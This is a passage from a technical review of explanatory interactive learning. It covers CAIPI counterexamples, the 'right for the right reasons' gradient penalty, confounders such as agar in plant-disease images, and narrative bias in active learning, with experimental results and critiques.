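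LIME can also misdescribe the classifier. If it leaves out a word that the classifier wrongly uses, the person cannot strike that word out and will probably record the prediction as right for the right reasons. *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, adds that explanations can be arbitrarily bad in the first rounds, when the classifier has learned very little. These explanations give the person plenty to correct but may also draw attention to the wrong parts of the item. The paper recommends showing explanations only after some initial rounds of labelling.

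Some classifiers barely respond to counterexamples. Teso and Kersting tested this with five-by-five-pixel images and two rules. One rule required the four corners to share a colour, and the other required the three middle pixels of the top row to have three different colours. Every image satisfied both rules or neither, so labels could not distinguish the rules. A simulated user picked one rule and marked any highlighted pixel that was not part of it.

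The classifier had 300 features, one for each pair of pixels that might match in colour. An ordinary support vector machine spread its weights over many of them, and the corrections barely changed it. They had more effect on a version trained to use few non-zero weights. This version tended towards the top-row rule by default, but it moved clearly towards the corner rule when the corrections supported that rule, and it learned the top-row rule faster when they supported that one.

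### The first tests used simulated users

In all of Teso and Kersting's learning experiments, a program supplied the feedback. It always gave the correct label and marked every irrelevant component that the explanation highlighted. The researchers trained real models on the resulting examples.

The largest experiment used Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small pictures of clothing in ten categories. The researchers added a four-by-four-pixel square to a corner of each picture. The square's shade indicated the category in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. They then added copies of every training picture with the square's pixels randomised.

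| | Accuracy on training pictures | Accuracy on test pictures |
|---|---|---|
| No corrections | 97.8% | 48.2% |
| 1 counterexample per picture | 93.8% | 82.1% |
| 3 counterexamples per picture | 92.2% | 85.1% |
| 5 counterexamples per picture | 92.4% | 85.8% |

One counterexample per picture removed most of the damage, and further copies helped little. A competing method that builds the correction into the training objective reached 85.3% on the test pictures.

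This experiment tested the counterexamples without the interactive loop. No algorithm chose which pictures to show, and the program corrected all the training pictures at once. A person would have had to mark the square tens of thousands of times to supply the same feedback. The result shows that a network can unlearn a confounder from perfect counterexamples, but not that a realistic number of corrections would be enough.

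The text experiment did run the full loop, with uncertainty sampling, on the same kind of atheism and Christianity messages that Ribeiro and colleagues used. Teso and Kersting first removed the headers, and with them the confounder that makes these messages a good test case. They took the "right" reasons from a feature-selection program, which listed about a fifth of the words as relevant. With corrections, the classifier's explanations matched this list better throughout training, both on the messages chosen for labelling and on held-out ones. But the list came from word statistics, so the experiment did not test whether human judgements about relevance would help.

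### Explanations and trust

Teso and Kersting also wanted explanations to help people judge whether a classifier deserves trust. Active learning makes this harder because it shows people mostly difficult items.

Seventeen undergraduates on an introductory deep-learning course answered a questionnaire about a system learning to recognise three-by-three black-and-white images in which both top corners were white. They saw three sessions of five rounds each, all with the same images, labels and predictions. The first three predictions were wrong and the last two were correct. The first session had no explanations, while the other two highlighted pixels as explanations. In one of these, the highlights settled on the two top corners from the fourth round, and in the other they never did.

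| Students who answered yes, out of 17 | No explanations | Explanations reach the right rule | Explanations never reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the system learn to classify correctly? | 11 | 13 | 5 |
| Did it learn the right rule? | 6 | 11 | 2 |
| Would you like to check it on ten more images? | 14 | 12 | 7 |

The students drew sensible conclusions about the rule. But bad explanations also made them doubt the predictions, even though the predictions were the same in every session. The number who thought the system had learned to classify correctly fell from 11 to 5, whereas good explanations raised it only to 13. This could be a problem for CAIPI, which needs people to accept a correct prediction while rejecting its explanation. A later experiment on explainable active learning found that people rarely do this.

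The students did not label or correct anything, and their answers were not fed back into a model. The questionnaire is evidence about how people read explanations over several rounds, but not about how good their corrections would be.

### Incomplete corrections and real photographs

Friedrich and colleagues included CAIPI's counterexamples among the six correction methods they compared, again with simulated feedback and retrained networks. With complete corrections, the counterexamples worked about as well as the best alternatives. Accuracy reached 98.9% on the digits with added squares. On the clothing images, it rose from 58.3% to 87.7%, compared with 89.1% for a network trained on clothing without squares.

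They then simulated a less careful user who marked only the top half of each square. The gain fell from 20 percentage points to 6.7 on the digits and from 29.4 to 3.4 on the clothing. As in the "Host" problem, the unmarked half of the square still reveals the answer in every counterexample. A method that penalises attention to the marked pixels during training gained 19.6 points on the digits with half of each square marked, almost as much as the 19.9 it gained with all of it marked. It also needed only a few dozen corrections, considerably fewer than the counterexample method.

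With counterexamples, marking an arbitrary patch of background changed accuracy by about one point or less. This means the earlier gains depended on what the corrections contained. But the patches covered neither the square nor the digit, so the test did not include the more damaging mistake of marking a relevant region.

The results were also weaker on real medical photographs. In a collection of skin-lesion images, coloured patches appear beside some benign lesions but not beside malignant ones, so a network can use them as a shortcut. Friedrich and colleagues removed images with patches from the test set and, during training, supplied corrections that marked the patches. Accuracy went from 88.4% without corrections to 87.5% with counterexamples, and LIME's score for attention to the patches fell only from 63.6% to 61.5%. None of the six methods improved accuracy on these images. The researchers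 found other possible confounders, including dark corners, so the networks may have replaced one shortcut with another.

### "CAIPI in Practice"

In *CAIPI in Practice*, Slany, Ott and colleagues (2022) had real people correct the explanations. They built an interface for people without machine-learning expertise and tested the algorithm on two tasks: telling chest scans from abdominal scans, and pullovers from T-shirts. The interface shows an image and its predicted category, and a button reveals the LIME explanation. If the prediction is right but the explanation is wrong, the person draws around the part of the image that matters and checks a preview before confirming.

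Slany and colleagues changed the algorithm in two ways. Their counterexamples contain only the region that the person marked as relevant, scaled, rotated and moved to another part of the frame. In half of the runs, people also corrected the explanations of wrong predictions, which the original CAIPI leaves uncorrected.

Each run began with 100 labelled images and continued for 100 rounds, each of which added one new image and retrained the network. *Enhancing Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* (Slany, 2025), a doctoral thesis on CAIPI, reports that two people provided 1,600 annotations over 16 runs. They were instructed to mark the entire object, which requires less medical judgement than finding a sign of disease. They corrected the explanations, while the correct labels came from the datasets.

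The table gives the best test accuracy reached in each run, in per cent.

| Counterexamples per correction | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scans, corrections for right predictions only | 96.02 | 95.42 | 94.51 | 96.75 |
| Scans, corrections for wrong predictions too | 96.83 | 97.48 | 96.92 | 97.52 |
| Clothing, corrections for right predictions only | 95.64 | 94.79 | 95.40 | 94.95 |
| Clothing, corrections for wrong predictions too | 94.33 | 95.02 | 94.24 | 94.10 |

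Accuracy did not rise consistently with the number of counterexamples, and correcting wrong predictions as well made no clear difference. In the column for zero counterexamples, the two versions of each task follow the same procedure, so the differences between their results, 0.8 points for the scans and 1.3 for the clothing, give a rough idea of the noise. Most of the other differences are no larger, and Slany and colleagues ran each condition only once.

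The explanations did not improve either. The researchers compared the area LIME highlighted with the area people had marked, dividing the overlap by the total area the two covered. This score stayed between about 40% and 45% for the scans and between 63% and 66% for the clothing, with no trend. The measure is questionable, though, because LIME often highlighted everything except the object, which gives an overlap of zero even though a person can easily make out the object.

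Slany and colleagues also report a more encouraging comparison, in which CAIPI with 200 labelled images matched ordinary training on far more. The same network reached 94.67% when trained on 14,000 scans and 95.26% when trained on 9,800 clothing pictures. But the runs without counterexamples matched these results too, so the corrections cannot explain why 200 labels were enough. Active learning may not explain it either, since the experiment had no comparison with 200 randomly chosen images. The tasks may have been easy enough to learn from 200 examples of any kind.

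The lack of a benefit does not contradict the earlier results. Teso and Kersting planted a confounder that ruined the uncorrected network, whereas these datasets had no known confounder and left little room for improvement. Slany and colleagues also suspect that their counterexamples were unrealistic, because they moved and rotated objects that appear near the centre of the test images. In a case like this, correcting explanations may take people a lot of extra work without improving the model.

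### Work since 2025

Slany's thesis examines why more counterexamples do not always help. It proves that in a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, counterexamples never make a tree less likely to split the data on a relevant feature. However, they do not necessarily make the forest's predictions more accurate. A counterexample copied from an unusual item may be correct but do little to improve predictions for ordinary items.

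This led Slany to propose a filter. The program makes no counterexamples if the chosen item's median distance to all other items is above a threshold, and five otherwise. The simulations used four tabular datasets, with a formula in place of the human annotator, and retrained the forests for 100 rounds. More counterexamples tended to help only on the diabetes data. On the heart-disease data, the forest missed an average of 11.4% of positive cases with no counterexamples, 7.8% with five and 6.8% with the filter, but results varied by 6 to 12 points between repetitions. On the income data, the filtered runs had exactly the same error rates as the runs without counterexamples, so the filter had probably blocked nearly all counterexamples.

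Slany also describes "catastrophic feedback forgetting", in which corrections make up too small a part of the training data to affect the retrained model's predictions. Slany's remedy stores the corrections as probabilistic logical rules and combines their conclusions with the model's predictions. EluciDebug avoids a similar problem by rescaling each edit as labels accumulate. Other variants in Slany's thesis use generative models to make more plausible counterexamples, or use corrections to reduce a model's reliance on attributes such as sex.

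Slany describes the 2022 experiment as the only one among CAIPI and closely related methods in which people revised explanations, and notes that nobody has systematically evaluated the interfaces.

*Interactive Program Synthesis for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (2025) describes a study in a neighbouring field that collected such corrections from more people. Its system writes a program from examples instead of fitting a classifier, and it does not use CAIPI's counterexamples. Twenty users taught it soccer tactics by demonstrating them and talking through what they were doing. The system explained what it had learned with its own narrated demonstration, and users corrected it in the same way. Eighteen of the 20 found the corrections easy to make, and the corrections brought the programs closer to the tactics users had in mind. Several said further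 rounds would probably have made the programs more accurate.

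## Plant disease images: penalising a network for looking at the wrong pixels

CAIPI passes a correction to the model by adding altered copies of an item to the training data. A correction can also enter the training objective directly, as a penalty that grows when the model relies on pixels a person has marked as irrelevant. *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) used such a penalty on a network that detected disease in sugar beet leaves. The network had reached 99% accuracy largely by using the gel the leaves lay on.

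### The leaves and the gel

The researchers infected sugar beet plants with the fungus *Cercospora beticola*, which causes leaf spot. They cut discs two centimetres wide from infected and healthy leaves, laid them on agar, a nutrient gel, and photographed each disc daily for five days with a hyperspectral camera, which records brightness at many wavelengths, including some in the infrared. This gave 504 images of healthy discs and 1,906 of infected ones, 2,410 in total. Only about half of the infected samples had visible spots. The researchers also made a second dataset by keeping only three wavelengths per image, to imitate ordinary colour photographs.

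The network had to classify each disc as healthy or infected. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on the two categories, was 99% on the hyperspectral images and 89% on the colour ones. Schramowski and colleagues found the 99% suspicious because some infected discs look healthy to the human eye.

The researchers checked the network with Grad-CAM, which produces a coarse saliency map. The last convolutional layer of an image network contains many grids, each recording where in the image a learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM weights each grid by how strongly the score for the predicted category responds to it, adds the weighted grids and keeps the positive part. The researchers then grouped the maps of all the test images by similarity and found two strategies. The hyperspectral network relied on large areas of leaf for healthy discs and on the agar for infected discs, even when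 the infected leaf had obvious spots. Measurements confirmed that the agar under infected discs reflected light differently from the agar under healthy ones, so the agar was a confounder.

A plant biologist examined the predictions and maps and decided that relying on the background was always wrong. The researchers applied this rule to every image with a mask that marked everything outside the leaf as irrelevant, then retrained the network from its initial weights. Schramowski and colleagues describe the interaction as simulated. Nobody corrected images one by one or responded to a second set of explanations.

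The biologist could apply her rule without knowing which part of a leaf shows an early infection. Schramowski and colleagues see this as an advantage of marking wrong reasons, because before the spots appear, even an expert may not know what a valid explanation would look like.

Schramowski and colleagues also gave 106 people an online questionnaire about a simulated system learning a simple rule, a larger version of the one Teso and Kersting had given to 17 students. As the system's accuracy rose from 50% to 100%, people who saw correct explanations, or none, became more confident that it had learned the right rule, while those whose explanations settled on a wrong rule did not. But the researchers had told everyone the right rule in advance, and people do not always draw the right conclusion from a saliency map. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), participants who saw saliency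 maps from an image classifier that relied on backgrounds did not convincingly reject it, and some still recommended it.

### The "right for the right reasons" loss

The penalty comes from Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*. Their training procedure minimises the sum of three terms:

L = Σₙ Σₖ −yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The first term is the prediction error. For image n, yₙₖ is 1 if k is the correct category and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the probability the network gives to category k. The term is small when the network gives the correct categories high probabilities.

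The second term is the penalty on wrong reasons. A_nd is 1 if the expert's mask marks pixel d of image n as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The derivative is the input gradient, which measures how much the network's log probabilities would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Squaring it penalises both increases and decreases. An image without a mask has A_nd = 0 everywhere and adds nothing to this term, so the expert doesn't have to annotate every image.

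The third term adds up the squares of the network's weights θᵢ, which discourages large weights. λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the second and third terms count.

Ross and colleagues penalise gradients on irrelevant pixels instead of rewarding gradients on relevant ones because nobody knows how large a relevant gradient should be, and it can legitimately be close to zero when the network is confident. They use gradients instead of LIME because training needs an explanation of every annotated image at every step. On their digit images, a gradient took 0.000045 seconds to compute and a LIME explanation took 1.54 seconds.

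An invented example shows how the penalty chooses between explanations that fit the data equally well. Suppose a model reduces each leaf image to two numbers, one for spots and one for agar. Both are +1 in every infected image and −1 in every healthy one. The model computes

score = w₁ · spots + w₂ · agar

and converts the score into a probability of infection, p = 1/(1 + e^(−score)). With two categories, the derivative in the penalty works out as w₂ · (1 − 2p) for the agar. The table gives the values for one image.

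| w₁ (spots) | w₂ (agar) | Probability of the correct category | Prediction error | Penalty before weighting by λ₁ | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 | 7.37 | 9 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.953 | 0.049 | 1.84 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.953 | 0.049 | 0 | 9 |

All three models predict equally well, so the first term does not distinguish between them. The third term slightly favours dividing the weight between spots and agar, while the penalty favours the model that uses only the spots. Because λ₂ is tiny (0.0001 in the experiments by Ross and colleagues), even a modest λ₁ gives the spots-only model the lowest total loss. In the real images, using only the spots lowers accuracy, because many infected leaves have no visible spots but can be identified from the agar.

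If λ₁ is too small, the network keeps using the confounder. If it is far too large, the prediction error has little effect on training, and Ross and colleagues found that the network then does no better than guessing. In the example's formula, for instance, the penalty is also zero when p = 0.5, so a model can avoid it by predicting 0.5 for every image.

The usual way to set such a weight is to try several values and keep the one with the best accuracy on held-out data. This fails when the held-out data contain the same confounder. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are of similar size, and found that being off by a factor of ten made little difference.

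They tested the penalty on digit images with a grey square in one corner, the same confounder that Teso and Kersting later added to clothing images. Test accuracy was 55% without masks. With masks on the squares, it rose to about 96%, the level of a network trained on ordinary digits. A smaller experiment used coloured images that fitted two rules equally well. The network switched from one rule to the other when about 1,000 images, 5% of the data, had masks, or when only fifty did if every training batch included some of them. No users took part in these experiments.

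### Accuracy before and after the correction

Schramowski and colleagues changed the loss to penalise gradients in the last convolutional layer, on which Grad-CAM is based, instead of gradients at the pixels. They set λ₁ to 20 for the hyperspectral network after comparing the resulting maps by eye.

After retraining, the hyperspectral network's maps highlighted only leaf tissue, and in infected discs they often highlighted the spots. But the researchers had chosen λ₁ to produce good maps, so the maps were not independent evidence that the correction had worked. Changing the background was a better test. The researchers had no images without the confounder, so they filled the area around each test leaf with a uniform value, either the average of the training backgrounds or the average of the whole training images.

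| Test images | Balanced accuracy, uncorrected | Balanced accuracy, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperspectral, original background | 99% | 95% |
| Hyperspectral, average background value | 81% | 87% |
| Hyperspectral, average value of the whole image | 50% | 82% |
| Colour, original background | 89% | 87% |

The correction changed the network's predictions as well as its maps. It lowered accuracy by four points on the original images but raised it by 6 or 32 points when the background changed, depending on the fill. With the second fill, the uncorrected network's accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing.

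The correction did not make the network ignore the background, though. The leaf pixels were the same in all three hyperspectral tests, so a network that used only the leaf would have scored 95% in each. The corrected network's score fell by 8 points with one fill and 13 with the other. It may still have used some information from the agar, or the artificial backgrounds may have disturbed it in some other way. Information from the agar could have reached it through the last convolutional layer, where each position draws on a wide patch of the image, so a position over the leaf can include information about the agar beside it.

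Schramowski and colleagues tried values of λ₁ from 0.1 to 1,000 on the colour network, and none produced acceptable maps in every run. After correction, the hyperspectral network relied mainly on wavelengths beyond the visible range, which the colour images lacked. A penalty can stop a network from relying on the wrong features with little loss of accuracy only if the data contain other features that predict the label.

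The same study applied the loss to photographs from a public collection in which many pictures of horses had a source tag in the corner. Correction moved the saliency maps away from the tag, but test accuracy fell from 78% to 73%. Some drop is expected if the tag also helped the network classify the test photographs. Without a test set in which the tag does not predict horses, the figures cannot show whether the corrected network is better at recognising them.

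### How a clean map can hide a confounder

A gradient describes how the output responds to small changes around one image. A network can have zero gradient on the confounder at every training image and still depend on it. Suppose the agar reading x is 0 in every healthy image and 1 in every infected one, and the network outputs

f(x) = 3x² − 2x³

as the probability of infection. The slope, 6x − 6x², is zero at x = 0 and at x = 1, so the penalty is zero and the saliency maps show nothing on the agar. Yet the output rises from 0 to 1 as the agar changes, and the prediction depends on nothing else. The slope is large in between, at x = 0.5, but no training image has that reading.

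*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) analyses this problem for Gaussian processes, a class of statistical models. It proves that setting the gradients to zero at the training points makes the model insensitive to the irrelevant feature elsewhere only if the model is very smooth, meaning that its output changes slowly everywhere. Forcing a model to be that smooth can also stop it from learning real distinctions. The same effect appeared in a small neural network, whose decision boundary ignored the irrelevant feature near each training point but curved in response to it over longer distances.

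Heo and colleagues propose changing the marked pixels during training and penalising the network for errors on the altered images. This resembles CAIPI's counterexamples, but in the main versions the program searches for the most damaging change, or computes a limit on the damage, instead of making random changes. The approach works less well when the mask covers many pixels. Suppose D irrelevant features all equal the correct answer, and one relevant feature equals the answer plus noise with variance 1/K. With random changes to the irrelevant features, a linear model gives the relevant one a weight of K/(K + D). For K = 10, that weight is 0.5 with 10 irrelevant features and 0.1 with 90. Heo and colleagues got their best results by combining this training with the gradient penalty. The combination cut the error rate by 20% to 90% compared with the best earlier method on four datasets.

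One way to check for a hidden confounder is to explain the corrected network with a method that was not used in training. In Friedrich and colleagues' digit experiments, LIME still highlighted a square that the penalised maps no longer highlighted. They ran the same comparison on clothing images. The table gives accuracy on test images where the square is uninformative, and a score for how much of the square each kind of map highlights. The benchmark is again the 89.1% accuracy reached without squares.

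| Training | Accuracy | Input-gradient map | Grad-CAM map | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 58.3% | 25.0% | 34.8% | 57.6% |
| Penalty on input gradients | 89.4% | 0.0% | 24.2% | 27.4% |
| Penalty on Grad-CAM | 78.6% | 2.1% | 4.6% | 38.1% |
| Reward for Grad-CAM on the clothing | 58.2% | 29.4% | 27.8% | 51.4% |

The Grad-CAM penalty worked best when judged by Grad-CAM, but accuracy was almost 11 points lower than with the penalty on input gradients. This matters for the plant study, which penalised Grad-CAM and also used Grad-CAM maps to choose the penalty's strength.

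A second explanation method can also mislead. The network trained with a penalty on input gradients had fully recovered its accuracy, but Grad-CAM and LIME still highlighted part of the square. Friedrich and colleagues found the reverse in an uncorrected digit network, where some Grad-CAM maps did not highlight the square even though it was clearly fooling the network. Disagreement between methods is a reason to investigate, but it does not show whether the confounder still affects the predictions.

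The more direct check is to test the network on data where the confounder is absent or no longer predicts the answer. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, compared this check with the evidence from maps. Their network had to count crosses in artificial images where the position of a small box also predicted the answer, and they reversed the link between box and answer for testing. The gradient penalty and several related methods improved both the maps and the test results. But one network was trained only on images with scrambled backgrounds, so it could never learn to use the box. It did well on the test, but its maps still highlighted the box.

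Viviano and colleagues used medical images from public collections, with masks that experts had drawn around the relevant anatomy. They arranged the data so that disease was correlated with the hospital or the camera angle, then changed that correlation in the test data. Correction methods improved accuracy on the test data, but networks whose saliency maps matched the masks better were not reliably more accurate. Viviano and colleagues suggest that the cause of the errors may not be confined to one part of the image. For example, a difference in image quality between two hospitals would affect the lungs as well as the background, so no mask could separate it from the disease.

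### Wrong and incomplete masks

The plant biologist's rule produced complete masks, but someone marking images by hand will miss parts of the confounder or mark the wrong area. Friedrich and colleagues therefore tested the penalties with the same incomplete and arbitrary masks used for CAIPI's counterexamples. The table shows the change in accuracy on the clothing images, in percentage points, compared with no correction.

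| Method | Arbitrary patch | Half of the square | Whole square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on input gradients | +1.4 | +24.2 | +31.1 |
| Penalty on Grad-CAM | +7.9 | +12.4 | +20.3 |
| Penalty based on influence functions | −37.3 | +16.0 | +29.3 |
| Reward for Grad-CAM on the clothing | −3.2 | +21.0 | −0.1 |

For the reward method, which needs the relevant area, the masks marked half or all of the item of clothing instead of the square.

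The penalty on input gradients behaved as a correction method should, gaining most of the available accuracy from incomplete masks and almost nothing from arbitrary ones. With the Grad-CAM penalty, arbitrary masks produced more than a third of the gain from correct ones. Influence functions, which estimate how training examples affect predictions, need second derivatives that make training slow and unstable, and Friedrich and colleagues think the arbitrary masks caused training to collapse. The reward method did far better when the masks marked half of the clothing than when they marked all of it. Better information should not make the method do worse, which suggests that its results are unstable.

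Friedrich and colleagues also tested corrections on a network that had already learned the shortcut, which is closer to an interactive loop, where people see a trained model before they correct it. They trained the network for 50 passes through the data without masks, then switched the correction on. The network recovered with four of the six methods they compared, including the input-gradient and Grad-CAM penalties. With the input-gradient penalty, accuracy dropped sharply at first, so someone judging by the first results after giving feedback might conclude that the feedback had done harm.

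### "Ignore this" and "attend to this"

The expert marked the agar as irrelevant, but could also have marked the spots as the part to use. Hagos, Curran and Mac Namee (2022), in *Impact of Feedback Type on Explanatory Interactive Learning*, compared these two kinds of feedback on clothing images with added squares. They trained one network for each condition, using a loss based on Grad-CAM and exact masks, with no feedback from people.

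In one dataset the squares appeared in random corners, while in the other each category had its own position for the square. The overlap score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the Grad-CAM map matches the item of clothing.

| Feedback | Accuracy, random corners | Accuracy, fixed positions | Overlap, random corners | Overlap, fixed positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.65% | 88.00% | 0.27 | 0.21 |
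| "Attend to this" | 85.20% | 84.50% | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| "Ignore this" | 85.53% | 86.21% | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Hagos and colleagues conclude that "ignore this" is the more valuable kind of feedback. It gave much better maps than the other kind, but its accuracy was 0.3 points higher on one dataset and 1.7 on the other, with one network per condition. Both kinds of feedback lowered accuracy. The authors consider the better maps worth the loss, but that view is hard to justify if corrections are meant to improve predictions.

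The uncorrected networks also relied little on the squares. Their maps barely overlapped with them (0.05 and 0.04), and their accuracy was close to what Friedrich and colleagues obtained on clothing without any squares, so the experiment mainly shows which feedback moves a Grad-CAM map towards the object. The comparison by Friedrich and colleagues is better evidence about shortcuts because the squares did mislead the network. There, rewarding attention to the clothing left accuracy at 58.2%, because a network can use the clothing and the square at the same time.

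### Effects on accuracy and fairness in gender classification

In *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification*, Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues (2026) tested whether such corrections make a classifier fairer. They took 1,830 photographs from a public collection, each showing one person, and one of the researchers labelled half of them male and half female. Classifiers trained on such photographs can pick up stereotyped associations with the surroundings. The researchers retrained a network with CAIPI's counterexamples, the gradient penalty, or both. A program supplied the feedback, using an existing outline of each person to mark everything outside it as irrelevant.

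They compared 22 settings with the uncorrected network. The settings differed in the method, the number of counterexamples per image, the explanation method, and whether the program corrected images on which the network was uncertain or images it had classified correctly with over 90% confidence. The table shows the baseline and four of these settings. The last two columns combine the reported accuracy with each sex's share of the errors.

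| Correction | Accuracy | Share of saliency on background | Men misclassified, per 100 images | Women misclassified, per 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.58% | 0.74 | 11.7 | 13.7 |
| 1 counterexample, unsure images | 75.42% | 0.70 | 11.6 | 13.0 |
| 5 counterexamples, unsure images | 71.19% | 0.82 | 14.8 | 14.0 |
| 5 counterexamples, confident images | 66.10% | 0.58 | 16.3 | 17.6 |
| Penalty and 1 counterexample, confident images | 74.85% | 0.54 | 11.8 | 13.4 |

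Only two of the 22 settings, those in the second and last rows, were more accurate than the baseline. The larger gain was 0.84 points, or about two photographs in a test set of 257.

Satriani and colleagues measure fairness by how evenly the errors split between men and women. They highlight five counterexamples on confident images as an improvement, because women's share of the errors fell from 53.8% to 52%. But the network made many more errors on both groups. Misclassified women rose from 13.7 to 17.6 per 100 photographs, and the split became more even only because misclassified men rose faster. Five counterexamples on unsure images gave the most even split, although the maps then put more weight on the background than before any correction. These results give little support to the idea that better maps lead to fairer predictions.

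The last row is more promising because the background's share of saliency fell by more than a quarter with no loss of accuracy. However, that share comes from the same kind of map that the penalty acted on, and the study did not test the networks on photographs with changed backgrounds. The outlines also include clothing, so the corrections could not address stereotypes about dress.

Satriani and colleagues found that correcting confident predictions, rather than the uncertain ones active learning usually targets, gave better maps in most settings and better accuracy whenever the penalty was used. With counterexamples alone, correcting uncertain predictions always gave better accuracy. Including confident predictions plausibly helps because a network that has learned a shortcut may be most confident where the shortcut is available, so uncertainty sampling can miss the images that would expose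 it.

### Does penalising wrong reasons teach the right ones?

In *Machine Learning from Explanations*, Tao and Shokri (2025) argue that the approach is misconceived because a network penalised for one wrong reason can still rely on any other, and nobody can list all the mistakes it might make. They think it is easier to specify the right reason. They recommend removing any known confounder from the data. They also object to adding the penalty to the prediction error, because the two terms can push the weights in opposite directions and leave the network stuck.

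Their alternative requires a mask over a feature that is enough to classify the image, such as the beak in photographs of two otherwise similar birds. Training alternates between two steps with separate objectives, so the objectives never conflict within a single update. The first step updates the whole network to predict the labels. The second gives the network a copy of the image with everything outside the mask blacked out, then adjusts one added layer so that the internal features of the full image resemble those of the masked copy.

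To avoid relying on saliency maps, Tao and Shokri tested the networks on new images to which the same rule applied. Some networks learned to distinguish simple drawings of foxes, which had triangular heads, from drawings of cats, which had round heads. Their test images showed only triangles and circles. The table gives average accuracy over 30 networks.

| Training images | Labels only | Gradient penalty | Two-step training |
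|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 58.7% | 61.6% | 77.2% |
| 100 | 62.3% | 60.6% | 81.3% |
| 500 | 76.4% | 79.5% | 89.0% |
| 1,000 | 84.6% | 82.2% | 91.6% |

The two-step method clearly did better, and the penalty had no consistent benefit. The two-step method's advantage disappeared when one category made up only a tenth of 1,000 training images, and all three methods scored 82% to 83%. All the tasks had two categories and small training sets, and the masks came from the researchers instead of from people responding to a model.

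The argument that a penalty only rules things out is correct. On Friedrich and colleagues' skin-lesion images, where other possible confounders remained, the Grad-CAM penalty reduced the score for attention to the coloured patches from 35.2% to 0.9%, but accuracy stayed at 88.4%. But Tao and Shokri go too far in citing Friedrich and colleagues as evidence that such methods often fail to beat ordinary training. On the images with added squares, the penalty on input gradients raised accuracy from 58.3% to 89.4%, while rewarding attention to the right region did not help.

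A penalty can do more than forbid one known shortcut. If the mask covers everything except the relevant region, the penalty also steers the network towards that region. Ross and colleagues tried this on their coloured images, where one of the two classification rules concerned the four corners. With a penalty on every pixel except the corners, the network needed fewer than 100 examples to reach 95% accuracy, compared with almost 10,000 without a penalty. With small training sets, penalising only the corners gave worse results than using no penalty. The plant masks fall between these cases, because they excluded the whole background but left the network to find the signs of disease within the leaf. This was as much as the biologist could specify with confidence.

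Even when users mark the right reason, the network may use other features as well. Tao and Shokri acknowledge that their method cannot force a network to use only the right features, although it did best on clean test images when they added misleading squares to the training data. Friedrich and colleagues recommend combining both kinds of feedback.

In the plant study, it is harder to justify penalising the network instead of removing the confounder from the data. The researchers had a mask for every leaf and could have trained on images with the agar blanked out. Ross and colleagues prefer a penalty because masks may be imprecise, and deleting the marked pixels could destroy useful information. That is a good reason when people draw rough outlines by hand, but a weaker one for a leaf disc on plain agar.

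Both remedies require someone to notice the confounder first, a condition that the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) attributes to many correction methods. Ross and colleagues avoid this by training a network, penalising the pixels with its largest gradients, training another, and repeating, so that an expert can choose among networks that rely on different features. On the digits with grey squares, the second network already matched the accuracy of one trained on ordinary digits. The network in *AIM* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2025) learns which regions of an image to keep from the labels alone, without an expert. This improved accuracy on photographs of birds against unfamiliar backgrounds. But if a background always appears with the same label in the training images, the labels don't indicate that the network should rely on the bird.

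## Explanatory guided learning: correcting for examples that overstate the model's quality

CAIPI chooses which predictions a person sees, usually the ones it is least sure about. But a model can also be wrong where it is sure, and the person may never see those mistakes. Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020) raised this objection to CAIPI and similar methods in *Toward Machine-Guided, Human-Initiated Explanatory Interactive Learning*. They call the resulting false impression of the model's quality narrative bias. Their remedy, explanatory guided learning (XGL), shows people a summary of the whole model and lets them choose the examples.

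### How confident errors stay out of sight

In an invented example, a classifier sorts 1,000 customer messages into complaints and praise. Two hundred are sarcastic complaints, such as "Great, thanks for losing my parcel". The training data contain no sarcasm, so the classifier relies on words like "great" and "thanks" and gives each of these messages a 99% probability of being praise. Another 100 messages have mixed wording and get probabilities near 50%. The classifier sorts the remaining 700 correctly and confidently.

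Uncertainty sampling picks the ten messages nearest 0.5 in each round, so all of them come from the mixed group. The classifier gets better at mixed messages and learns nothing about sarcasm.

| Round | Errors among the ten messages shown | Error rate the person sees | Error rate on all 1,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 30% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 10% | 21% |
| 3 | 0 | 0% | 20% |
| 4 | 0 | 0% | 20% |

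From the third round on, the person sees only correct predictions, even though the classifier gets one message in five wrong. The explanations don't reveal these errors because they cover only the messages shown.

Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020), in *Machine Guides, Human Supervises*, a follow-up paper, define narrative bias after T rounds as

NB = (1/T) · Σₜ Lₜ(xₜ) − R_T

Lₜ(xₜ) is the loss of the round-t model on the item shown in that round, here 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. R_T is the latest model's average loss over all items. With ten messages per round, the first term becomes the average of the error rates the person saw, so NB = (0.3 + 0.1 + 0 + 0)/4 − 0.20 = −0.10. A negative value means the model looks better than it is.

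The formula compares everything the person has seen with the latest model, so early errors count against a model that has since improved. If only 50 of the messages were sarcastic, the final error rate would be 5% and NB would be +0.05, which would make the model look worse than it is even though the person had just seen two rounds without an error. The formula also gives every round equal weight. This may be acceptable, since Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, found that the order in which errors appear has only small effects on people's feedback.

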